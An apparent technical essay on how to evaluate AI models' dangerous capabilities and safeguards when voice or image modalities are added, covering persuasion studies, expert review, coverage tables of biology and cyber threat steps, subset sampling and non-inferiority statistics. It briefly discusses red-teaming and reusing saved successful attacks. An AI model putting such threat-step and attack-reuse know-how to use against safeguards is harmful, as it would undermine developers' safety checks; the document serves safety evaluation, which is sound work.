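OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. It rated the voice version Low risk and the text version just inside Medium, using thresholds it had fixed in advance. The two studies differed too much to show that the model was less persuasive in speech.

In the text study, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's views on selected political topics, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of 12 comparisons. In the voice study, which surveyed more than 3,800 people, OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences instead. Recordings of GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of recordings of people, and conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with another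 person. A week later, GPT-4o's effect was close to zero in both cases.

Each result is relative to a different human baseline. Suppose a human article moves opinion by three points and a human recording moves it by five. An AI article that matches the human one also moves opinion by three points, while an AI recording with 78% of the human effect moves it by

0.78 × 5 = 3.9 points

The AI would then be more persuasive in speech than in text, even though the spoken version did worse against its human competitor. To measure the effect of modality, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign people to read or hear the same argument, then ask both groups the same questions.

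### Why Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 got different results

The expert review of Images 2.0 gave OpenAI a reason to treat the model as High in biology. Five months later, converted questions put both models in Images 2.5 below High. On the face of it, a newer and better image generator had become less dangerous. But almost everything about the two assessments was different:

| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
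|---|---|---|
| Task | Draw something that could help a novice | Answer an existing language-model question inside a picture |
| What counted | The picture | The final answer written in it |
| Judgement | A bioweapons expert | The question's existing grading criteria |
| Standard | Accurate enough to potentially help a novice | The High threshold |
| Finding | Some pictures met the standard | Neither model reached the threshold |

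The findings are consistent. The expert found only that some pictures might help a novice, not that Images 2.0 was High. A model could produce a few such pictures without providing the meaningful help that the threshold requires.

The models may also differ. A general loss of drawing ability seems unlikely, since OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 makes more accurate infographics, but the new models might be less likely to comply with requests for harmful material. On OpenAI's general safety prompts, the two models in Images 2.5 turned the request into a safe picture 77.0% and 79.4% of the time, against 75.2% for Images 2.0. This is weak evidence at most, because the gain is small and OpenAI reports no biology category.

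The tasks are a more likely explanation, because a model that fails hard laboratory questions may still draw a well-known procedure clearly enough to worry an expert. Expert review is also more sensitive to rare successes, since a few dangerous pictures among hundreds are enough to concern an expert, while a few extra right answers barely change an average score.

OpenAI has published results for only two of the four combinations of model and method:

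| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of pictures | Some might help a novice | Not published |
| Converted questions | Not published | Below High |

Filling in the other two would help explain much of the difference. The expert should review pictures that both models drew from the April prompts, without knowing which model drew which. If the expert is equally worried by the pictures from Images 2.5, the method explains most of the difference. If the new pictures are harmless but both models get similar scores on the converted questions, the newer model probably has as much knowledge as the old one but shows less of it in its pictures. If the new pictures are harmless and Images 2.0 also scores much higher on the converted questions, the models differ in capability.

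The developer would still need to separate the effect of the task from that of the standard. The expert could help by applying the April standard to the pictures from the converted test, including the scratchpads. If the expert finds useful help in pictures that the original criteria marked wrong, those criteria were too narrow. All these runs should use the same reasoning mode and have the same safeguards switched off, to avoid adding new differences.

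The work should not be especially hard, because Images 2.0 was still available in September. OpenAI ran it on the same general safety prompts as the new models and compared the outcomes with an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and measures whether the differences favour one model more than chance would explain. Using the same prompts for both models makes it easier to detect small changes, such as the statistically significant increase in safe pictures from 75.2% to 77.0%. OpenAI could have run the biology prompts in the same way, though the expert would have needed more time. OpenAI also cautions that its automated grader can make mistakes and that the results apply only to the fixed set of prompts and the set-ups it tested.

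### How reliable an expert's judgement is

OpenAI reports one expert's judgement on biology, but in the general safety test its automated grader judged each image 10 times and used the consensus. Repetition mostly removes random variation, and a grader that misapplies a rule can make the same mistake 10 times, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the expert. But repetition also shows how stable the grader is, which nobody can estimate for an expert who judges each picture once.

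More experts help, but the effect depends on how the developer combines their answers. Suppose that each expert recognises 70% of the truly dangerous pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for flagging a picture | Dangerous pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert flags it | 70% | 10% |
| At least one of three flags it | 97% | 27% |
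| At least two of three flag it | 78% | 3% |

The second rule is safer for supporting a verdict of "below High", because missing a dangerous picture is the worse mistake. The experts can then discuss the flagged pictures and discard the false alarms. A majority vote makes more sense when the developer wants to compare two models and needs a stable count. Experts with similar training will share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller.

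The developer should also measure how far the experts agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when most pictures are harmless. Suppose two experts review 100 pictures and each flags 10, but only five pictures are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. However, two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree on

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

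(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the experts agree much less than the 90% suggests. They may have different ideas of what a novice needs, and the developer should resolve that before relying on either opinion.

A written marking guide would make the results easier to repeat, even if the material has to stay secret, because another expert could apply it to a later model. For GPT-4o's biology study, OpenAI developed the questions and detailed grading rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which had experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. A similar guide for diagrams could score accuracy, completeness and ease of use separately.

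Red-teaming is harder to repeat, since people think of new attacks and learn from one another. GPT-4o's third and fourth red-teaming phases each had 65 people, but the model, the interface and the safeguards changed between phases, so a fall in successful attacks would be hard to interpret. A developer can save the successful attacks and run them again on later models. It should keep some of them out of safety training, because a model that has learned to refuse those requests may still fail on similar ones. The developer also needs fresh red-teaming each time to find faults that the saved attacks don't cover.

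### Adding a text baseline

Even careful experts can't tell whether a diagram adds anything if they never see the equivalent text. The developer can fix this with paired native tasks, in which the model completes the same goal once in text and once in the new modality.

Suppose Larch, the invented model, can now draw diagrams as well as write. Its developer asks it to explain a set of laboratory procedures, once in writing and once as a diagram. Specialists grade both sets of answers with the same guide. They shouldn't know which model or model version produced an answer, but they can see whether it is a diagram.

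One way around this is to have an assistant write down everything the diagram contains. Specialists can then compare that description with Larch's original text without knowing which is which. If the description contains correct information that the text lacks, drawing has brought out a capability that the text test missed. If the two contain the same information, the diagram could still be easier to follow, which can only be tested by having people use it.

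OpenAI already had much of the design for such a study. In the GPT-4o biology evaluation, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o or with a research version that did not refuse. The internet group showed how well people could do without the model. Adding a group that spoke with the research version would have directly tested whether speech made the same knowledge more useful.

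Larch's developer could run a similar study with novices and a harmless laboratory task:

| What the novices have | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| The internet | 20% |
| The internet and Larch in text | 30% |
| The internet and Larch in text with diagrams | 45% |

Larch's text adds 10 points and the diagrams add another 15. With only the first and last groups, the developer would know that the product helped by 25 points but not how much of that came from the diagrams. If it had only the last two groups, it would know what the diagrams added but not how much Larch helped overall. The people who grade the finished work don't need to see what help each novice had, so they can be blind to the modality.

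A study like this is slow and expensive and needs many participants to measure a modest difference. A harmless task also may not need the same skills as a dangerous one. A developer could reasonably start with the paired expert review and recruit novices only if the diagrams contained new information or looked much easier to follow. If it skips the novice study, it should not claim to have shown that diagrams make no difference to a beginner.

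## Choosing which evaluations to run again

Testing a model in a new modality can cost much more than testing it in text. Gan, Held and Yang (*Putting HUMANS first*, 2026) report that audio evaluation takes 10 to 100 times as many tokens as text evaluation. They spent about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees to run 18 audio models on about 16,000 examples. A developer that adds speech to its model will therefore probably re-run only some of the parent model's evaluations. This subset can represent the full set only if the developer knows what the full set should contain and can explain how it chose the subset.

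### A coverage table

Coverage is the share of the relevant threats, tasks and conditions of use that a set of tests includes. A developer can assess it by listing the steps of each threat and asking what the new modality changes at each one. OpenAI's biology study of GPT-4o covered five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

The table below uses broader steps and covers Larch, the invented model, which now has a camera, a voice and image generation. Larch's developer has tested every step in text and also has some questions with still photographs of failed experiments. "Empty" means that the modality could plausibly matter and the developer has no test for it.

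| Step | Text | Seeing | Drawing | Hands-free live help | Conditions to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: planning | Tested | Little change | Empty (plans as diagrams) | Little change | Language |
| Biology: acquiring | Tested | Empty (identifying items on camera) | Little change | Little change | Language, image quality |
| Biology: doing the work | Tested | Empty (live view of the bench) | Empty (pictures of a set-up) | Empty (one step at a time) | Noise, length |
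| Biology: troubleshooting | Tested | Partly tested (still photographs) | Empty (annotated corrections) | Empty (questions in mid-task) | Noise, image quality, length |
| Cyber: finding a weakness | Tested | Empty (screens that users can't copy from) | Little change | Little change | Language |
| Cyber: running an attack | Tested | Little change | Little change | Empty (spoken orders to a coding agent) | Noise, length |

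Nine of the 18 cells for the new modalities are empty, and old text tasks can't fill them, so they need native tests. A developer that looked only at its list of evaluations would think it had covered every step, because the text column is full. The "little change" entries are judgements, and the developer should write down a reason for each, because a wrong judgement hides a gap.

Each condition of use multiplies the number of cells. With three languages, two noise levels and two conversation lengths, 18 cells become 216. Instead of running them all, the developer can give each task a randomly chosen combination of conditions. This shows whether noise matters on average, but it could easily miss a failure that occurs only in long, noisy calls in one language.

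### Four selection rules

For the tasks that already exist, the developer has to decide which to repeat. Each way of choosing supports a different claim:

| Rule | What the developer runs | What it can claim | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tasks drawn by lot from the whole suite | An estimate for the whole suite | Rare gains |
| Stratified | Tasks drawn by lot within each group | An estimate for the suite and for each group | Rare gains within a group |
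| Nearest to the threshold | Tasks the parent almost solved, or evaluations where its score almost changed the verdict | Whether a small general gain would matter | Gains on tasks the parent never came close to solving |
| Most likely to be affected | Tasks where the modality could plausibly help | Whether gains appear where the developer expects them | Gains that nobody expected |

Only random and stratified sampling let the developer generalise to tasks it didn't run, because they give every task a known chance of selection. Stratifying also ensures that the sample doesn't miss a whole type of task by chance. METR's assessment of GPT-4o, for example, used 86 tasks in 31 families, so a developer could sample every family with 31 runs.

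To choose tasks near the threshold, evaluators need more detail than a pass or a fail. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 10 attempts at each hacking challenge, and records of repeated attempts show which tasks a model solves occasionally. If speech made Larch slightly better at everything, its results on those tasks would probably change first.

The developer can find the tasks that a new modality is most likely to affect by reading through the parent model's failures. GPT-4o often failed hacking challenges because it stuck to a strategy that wasn't working, missed a key insight or printed files so large that they filled its working memory. Adding speech would fix none of these problems. But if a model failed because the user had described an experiment badly, letting it see the experiment through a camera might well fix the problem.

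OpenAI mostly followed this last rule for GPT-5.5 Pro and Images 2.5. But it does not explain how it chose the tasks for Images 2.5, so readers can't tell whether the results cover whole evaluations or a convenient part of them.

If a targeted test finds nothing, the developer has learned only that no dangerous new ability appeared where it looked.

### Why easy conversion biases the sample

Developers may unintentionally follow a fifth rule, which is to run whatever converts easily. OpenAI did this when it left code and notation out of GPT-4o's spoken tests. But a task usually converts easily because its content depends little on its form. A multiple-choice question about virology is much the same in print, in speech or in a picture, so the new modality adds little. A sample of such tasks will therefore tend to show no change.

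Leaving out tasks that convert badly can bias the results in either direction. Long calculations are hard to convert to speech and harder to follow by ear, so omitting them probably makes a voice model look more capable than it is. For an image generator, the omitted tasks may be those where a diagram helps most, which would make the model look safer than it is.

A larger sample doesn't help. Suppose that 400 of Larch's 600 tasks convert easily and that Larch passes 24% of them in speech. Its pass rate on the whole suite is then

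(400 × 24% + 200 × unknown) ÷ 600

This could be from 16%, if Larch fails all the other tasks, to 49%, if it passes them all. The text results make some of that range implausible, but only if speech affects both groups of tasks in about the same way, which is what the developer was trying to find out. The developer can either limit its claim to the 400 tasks or convert a small random sample of the other 200 by hand and weight the sample's results to represent all 200.

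### Re-running 150 of 600 tasks

Suppose now that Larch's developer can convert all 600 tasks, but can only afford to run 150 in speech. It draws them at random, and Larch passes 30, or 20%. With N tasks in the suite, n in the sample and a pass rate of p, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)]

= 1.96 × √[0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 149] ≈ 5.6 points

The term (1 − n/N) narrows the interval because the developer has already run a quarter of the suite. If the developer ran all 600 tasks, the interval would shrink to zero, but the developer would still learn nothing about tasks outside the suite, such as those in the empty cells of the coverage table.

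The developer can do better by using the text results, which it already has for every task. Say that Larch passed 20% of the 600 tasks in text, but 22% of the 150 that happened to be drawn. The sample was slightly too easy, and the developer can correct for that:

estimate = text score on all 600 + (speech score − text score on the 150)

= 20% + (20% − 22%) = 18%

The uncertainty now comes only from tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose 15 of the 150 did, with nine lost in speech and six gained. If c is the share that changed, and gains and losses are nearly balanced, the interval extends by about

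1.96 × √[(1 − n/N) × c ÷ (n − 1)]

= 1.96 × √[0.75 × 0.10 ÷ 149] ≈ 4.4 points

Without the text results, the developer would have needed about 210 tasks for the same precision. The correction helps only while c, the share of tasks that change outcome, is smaller than p(1 − p), which is 16% here. Above that, the text results add more noise than they remove.

Both intervals are about averages, and a catastrophic risk may depend on a handful of tasks. Suppose speech lets Larch solve just three of the 600 tasks that it could not solve before. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

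(450 × 449 × 448) ÷ (600 × 599 × 598) ≈ 42%

The developer would have to run 379 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%. Even if it found all three, they would raise the average by only half a point, far too little to detect with either interval.

These figures also assume that Larch solves a newly solvable task every time it tries. If it succeeds half the time and gets one attempt at each task, there is a 67% chance that the developer will see no success on any of the three. Four attempts at each task reduce this to 45%, but more attempts can't bring it below 42%, which is the chance that none of the three tasks is in the sample.

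Stratifying helps if the developer has a good idea of where to look. Suppose it thinks speech could matter on 60 of the tasks. It runs all 60 and a random 90 of the other 540, so the total is still 150. Larch passes 30 of the 60 and 15 of the 90. Simply adding these up gives a pass rate of 30%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many of the special tasks. Weighting each group by its true size gives

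(60 ÷ 600) × 50% + (540 ÷ 600) × 16.7% = 20%

Without the text correction, the interval is about 6.4 points, a little wider than for the simple random sample. But the developer is certain to run the three newly solvable tasks if they are among the 60. If it guessed wrong and all three are among the other 540, the chance of running none of them rises from 42% to 58%.

### Research on small subsets

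Researchers have spent several years looking for ways to choose test questions that estimate a model's score better than a random sample does. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a language model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000.

Many of the methods since then use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

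P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information the question gives about the model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P). Fluid benchmarking updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and then picks the remaining question that would give the most information.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six safety benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to bioweapons. The 78 questions it selected ranked models in nearly the same order as the full test (a correlation of 0.90). But 78 random questions gave 0.86, so selecting them by this method added little.

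A correct ranking is also not enough for a risk verdict. If speech added 10 points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but some models might cross a threshold.

A more serious problem is that these methods avoid the questions that matter most for detecting rare gains. If a is 1, a question that the model answers correctly half the time gives 0.25 units of information, while one that it answers correctly 2% of the time gives about 0.02. In building fixed subsets for reuse, Spagliardi and colleagues also dropped questions on which the models' results barely varied. With 29 models, those were the questions on which all the models had the same result. This makes sense for ranking text models, but a camera might help a model answer a question that every text model fails.

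The best evidence on when small subsets fail comes from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions for each new model. In one experiment, the new models were similar to the earlier ones that the methods had learned from. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and had to predict the scores of the top 30%. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

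| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of many random samples, plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that did best on similar models did almost three times worse than a plain random sample on stronger ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern on seven other datasets, where, on stronger models, random sampling beat every structured method except AIPW.

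Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) takes the average of a random sample and corrects it with predictions based on earlier models' results. If the prediction for each task is the parent's text result, the formula reduces to the one that gave Larch 18%. AIPW is reliable because bad predictions mostly make its estimate less precise without biasing it. Its advantage still depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

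The main worry with an inherited verdict is that the model may be better in the new modality than its parent was in text. Most of the sophisticated methods fail in that case. A developer defending a "below High" verdict should therefore use a random sample corrected by the text results, even if another method looks more precise on past models.

Other researchers choose whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.93 points, because two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that choosing benchmarks by how well they predicted all the others worked best.

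This kind of prediction estimates how a typical model with the same few scores would do. A new modality matters for risk when it makes a model atypical, for instance by adding one narrow skill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data. Their method may be more useful for flagging unexpected results. If Larch's spoken score is far above the score predicted from its other scores, the developer should find out why.

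### Whether text-chosen questions work in another modality

A question that distinguishes stronger text models from weaker ones may not do so for voice models. Its difficulty can change when a model hears it instead of reading it, and some questions change more than others, as the uneven drop in Qwen2.5-Omni's performance on speech showed.

The closest evidence is from Gan and colleagues, who compared 10 ways of choosing small subsets from 40 audio tasks. They measured how well each subset's scores matched the full benchmark on models that had played no part in the selection. The table shows the correlations:

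| How they chose the examples | 20 examples | 50 examples | Average, 10 to 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, balanced across tasks | 0.718 | 0.856 | 0.891 |
| By the meaning of the words | 0.627 | 0.877 | 0.856 |
| By the sound | 0.445 | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| By words, sound and earlier audio models' scores | 0.831 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Where audio models' scores varied most | 0.628 | 0.716 | 0.742 |

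Choosing examples by their words alone was slightly better than choosing at random at 50 examples, but worse overall. Gan and colleagues grouped the examples by meaning and did not use text models' results, so this is not quite a test of questions chosen on text models. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a subset built for text to beat a random one in speech.

Their best method needed scores from earlier audio models, which a developer may not have for a new modality. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by working with scattered results from models that did not all answer the same questions. *Scales++* (2025) selects questions without any earlier scores. It instead makes ℓ model calls to describe each of the N questions, and then runs k of them on each of m models, so the total is

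k × m + ℓ × N

Describing all 600 tasks, at one call each, and then running 150 of them on one model takes 750 calls, while running the whole suite takes 600. The method is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the descriptions on several models or if describing a task takes much less compute than running it. Describing is likely to take much less for a long hacking challenge, but not for a multiple-choice question.

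Once a developer has run a full suite of its own tests in the new modality, it can check whether the questions it would have chosen based on the text results predict the full score better than random samples of the same size. Until then, random selection is safer.

### A cheap screen before the full suite

The developer does not have to decide at the start how much to run. It can begin with a cheap screen, such as the 150 tasks, and fix in advance which results will make it run more. Larch's developer might use these triggers:

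| Result of the screen | Next step |
|---|---|
| The top of the interval (22.4% for Larch) reaches the level at which the verdict could change | Run the full suite |
| Larch solves a dangerous task that it repeatedly failed in text, and solves it again on a second try | Run every task of that type, at the strongest settings |
| More than 16% of tasks change outcome | Stop using the text results as a baseline and run the full suite |
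| The coverage table has an empty cell | Build a native test, whatever the screen shows |

The second trigger needs repeated text runs to rule out luck. The developer should also set the triggers before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why one surprising success doesn't count.

If the full suite is needed a fraction t of the time, the average number of tasks is

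n + t × (N − n)

If a 150-task screen triggers the full suite one time in five, the average is 150 + 0.2 × 450 = 240 tasks, or 40% of the 600 in the full suite. A sensitive trigger is therefore practical, and a false alarm adds only the remaining 450 tasks.

Changes to the product should also trigger a reassessment, as OpenAI has promised for new tools in GPT-Live. A screen run without a tool is weak evidence about a product that has it, and a clean result applies only to the conditions in which the developer ran the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that, in its alignment tests, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

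The developer also has to decide whether to use the same 150 tasks for every release. A fixed set makes successive versions easier to compare, but if it omits the three newly solvable tasks, every release will be tested without them. With a fresh random draw for each release, the chance of having missed all three falls from 42% after one release to about 3% after four, as long as Larch can still solve them. Keeping part of the set fixed and redrawing the rest gives some of both benefits.

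## The statistics of showing that little has changed

OpenAI described the fall in GPT-Live-1's emotional reliance score on real users' audio, from 0.88 to 0.82, as not statistically significant. This means only that chance could plausibly produce a fall this large between two equally safe models, not that the new model is as safe as the old one.

OpenAI does not give the number of conversations. Suppose there were 100, each scored safe or unsafe, and 11 got worse and five got better. The score falls by six points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 14. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not significant. But it also includes a loss of 13 points, which would more than double the share of unsafe replies. With 1,000 conversations and the same proportions, the six-point fall would be clearly significant.

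The card for GPT-5.5 Instant has a similar problem. OpenAI calls the model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor in every category of forbidden content except gore and sexual content. Hate therefore counts as comparable, although its score fell by 7.7 points and the significant drop for sexual content was only 5.1 points. The hate set was probably smaller or its results more variable. OpenAI also finds no meaningful difference in bias because the models' confidence intervals overlap, but two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant.

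This mistake is old and common. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

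### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new result is worse than the reference by at least a set amount, the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data rule it out. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If C is the effect of the established drug, T the effect of the new one and M the margin, the two hypotheses are

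H₀: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by M or more)

H₁: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than M, or better)

The researcher calculates a confidence interval for C − T, and the new drug passes if the upper end is below M. The FDA wrote this guidance for showing that drugs work and explicitly excludes drug safety from it, so AI developers can use its reasoning but can't cite the FDA as an authority for applying it to AI risk.

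An equivalence test rules out a large change in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and require both to pass.

The reversal also changes the developer's incentives. In an ordinary test, a small sample makes it easier to report that nothing changed. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample gives a wide interval, and the new model fails. Suppose a developer will accept a fall of up to two points in the share of safe replies:

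| Estimated fall | Interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.5 to 1.5 | Not significant | Passes |
| 0.5 points | −3 to 4 | Not significant | Fails, because there is too little data |
| 1.2 points | 0.6 to 1.8 | Significant | Passes |
| 4 points | 2.5 to 5.5 | Significant | Fails, because the fall is too large |

The result in the third row does occur in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether models' scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models had a statistically significant gap between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and all four models passed the test.

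The second row shows the more common problem. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied models that developers had compressed to cut running costs, another case where people say that little has changed. In about 71% of 1,707 published comparisons with the original model, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out a two-point difference. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none came with a margin set in advance.

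### Deriving the margin

The margin should be based on how far the parent scored from the threshold. The FDA starts with the largest margin that could make sense, the whole known effect of the established drug, and then usually picks a smaller one to preserve most of the benefit. For a capability verdict, the largest possible margin is the distance between the parent's score and the score that would change the verdict. The developer then has to subtract whatever the new test is likely to miss.

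Suppose Larch scored 46% on a biology test in text, and that 55% is again the sign of dangerous capability. The distance is nine points. With the same allowances as before, four points for converting the questions to speech and three for better settings, the margin is

9 − 4 − 3 = 2 points

If the developer improves the conversion so that it lowers the score by only one point, the margin grows to five points. As the next part shows, this can reduce the number of questions needed from about 1,550 to about 250, so supporting the verdict by fixing the synthetic voice may take much less work than writing more questions.

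If Larch had scored 50% in text, the same deductions would leave nothing, and no amount of data could support the inherited verdict. The developer would have to use a better test or treat the voice version as over the threshold.

This calculation requires a score that marks the threshold, and OpenAI rarely publishes one. The closest example is in TroubleshootingBench, its test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols, for which OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4% as an "indicative threshold". In cybersecurity, OpenAI regards excellent results on all three of its main tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. A developer without such a score can still set a margin for each test, but it should explain why a change of that size would not have altered its overall judgement.

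For a safeguard verdict, the largest possible margin is the gap between the parent's measured performance and the lowest level the developer would have accepted. If Larch gives safe replies to 97% of harmful requests in text and the developer's case for release needs at least 94%, that gap is three points. Using all of it would double the rate of unsafe replies from 3% to 6%, so it is sensible to state a safeguard margin both in points and as a multiple of the parent's failure rate.

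The reference should also stay the same from one release to the next. If each new voice model is allowed to be two points worse than the previous one, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the model the developer originally assessed, even though every comparison passed.

### Which direction counts as worse

A capability verdict and a safeguard verdict need the same test with the signs reversed:

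| Inherited verdict | Dangerous change | The new modality passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Below a capability threshold | The model scores higher | The upper end of the interval for (new score − parent's score) is below the margin |
| Safeguards are sufficient | The share of safe replies falls | The upper end of the interval for (parent's share − new share) is below the margin |

A developer that tested in the wrong direction could approve the change the test was meant to catch. For example, if Larch's biology score rose by 12 points in speech, the model would easily pass a test of whether speech was "no worse" than text.

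A developer whose parent model is rated High in biology but not Critical needs both tests, one for the safeguards and one for the "not Critical" part of the verdict. It needs a two-sided equivalence test only for a stronger claim, such as that text scores can replace speech scores from now on.

### Pairing the items

When two models answer the same questions, the developer should compare them question by question. Four things can happen:

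| | New modality right | New modality wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | No change | Lost (b) |
| **Text wrong** | Gained (c) | No change |

Only b and c affect the difference in score, which is (b − c) ÷ n for n questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a version of McNemar's test (1947) to detect small losses when engineers change how a model runs. If the change made no difference overall, each question whose outcome changed was equally likely to be lost or gained, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often b + c coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

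McNemar's test looks for a difference, so a result that isn't significant has the weakness described above. But the same counts also give the interval for a non-inferiority test. If d is the share of questions that changed outcome and the true difference is close to zero, the standard error of the difference is about

√(d ÷ n)

For two separate sets of n questions with a pass rate of p, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]. If p is 50% and the result differs between modalities on 10% of questions (d), asking the same questions in both modalities gives the same precision with a fifth as many questions.

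### How many items a margin needs

The new modality passes if the observed change plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. This allows a 5% chance of passing when the true change is exactly as large as the margin. The developer also wants a good chance of passing when nothing has changed, called the power of the test. For 80% power, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Solving for n gives

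n = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × d ÷ margin²

where z_alpha is 1.645 and z_beta is 0.842. The required numbers are:

| Share of items that change outcome (d) | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,090 | 770 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 6,180 | 1,550 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 12,370 | 3,090 | 495 |
| 0.34 | 21,020 | 5,260 | 840 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. If the margin is two points and the real change is one point in the dangerous direction, the number also quadruples, because only one point of the margin is left. The FDA's usual standard is stricter, allowing a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, and would raise every number by about a quarter.

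Singh uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence, where it gives too small a sample. Both tests have to pass, and with 1,550 items and no true difference, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,140 items.

d is hard to guess. In Singh's data on compressed models, d was typically 0.14 on MMLU, a broad exam, and 0.048 on GPQA, a harder science test, so the harder test needs fewer questions. Changing modality probably changes more outcomes than compression does. The last row uses the result for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had different outcomes in text and speech on 340 of 1,000 puzzles. A developer can run about 100 questions in both modalities to get a first estimate of d, and should then plan for a somewhat higher value.

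A capability test can need far fewer items when the model is plainly worse in the new modality. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 12.6 points lower on those puzzles. If that is the true difference, fewer than 70 puzzles would usually be enough to show that speech had not raised its score by five points or more. The developer would then need to focus on checking that the low score was real.

OpenAI's biology tests are small by these standards. If d is 0.10, these are the smallest margins they can support with 80% power:

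| Evaluation | Questions | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 4.2 points |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 7.6 points |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, in 52 protocols | 6.3 to 10.9 points |

These margins apply even if the developer runs every question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a sample from a much larger, unwritten pool. This suits a risk verdict because an attacker will not keep to the questions in ProtocolQA.

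### The GPT-4o figures

On the same prompts, GPT-4o's share of "not unsafe" replies was 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio. Since OpenAI gives no sample size, assume that each figure rests on 500 independent items. Without the paired results, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 500] ≈ 1.5 points

and the 95% interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of almost five. The unsafe share could therefore have doubled from 5% to almost 10%. With only 100 items, the interval would extend to a loss of more than eight points.

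OpenAI has the paired results and could calculate a narrower interval. If 20 of the 500 prompts became unsafe in audio and 10 became safe, the upper end would be 4.1 points instead of 4.9. Publishing the two counts would let readers do this calculation without revealing any prompts.

OpenAI did not set a margin, so it is too late to say whether GPT-4o passed. A reader can still work out the smallest margin that it would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its own results this way, to avoid choosing a margin to suit the data. For GPT-4o, under the same assumptions and with a 5% error rate, it is

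2 + 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 4.5 points

This is a useful way to describe an old result, but it can't replace a margin the developer fixed beforehand, because every result passes at some margin.

### The Images 2.5 safety table

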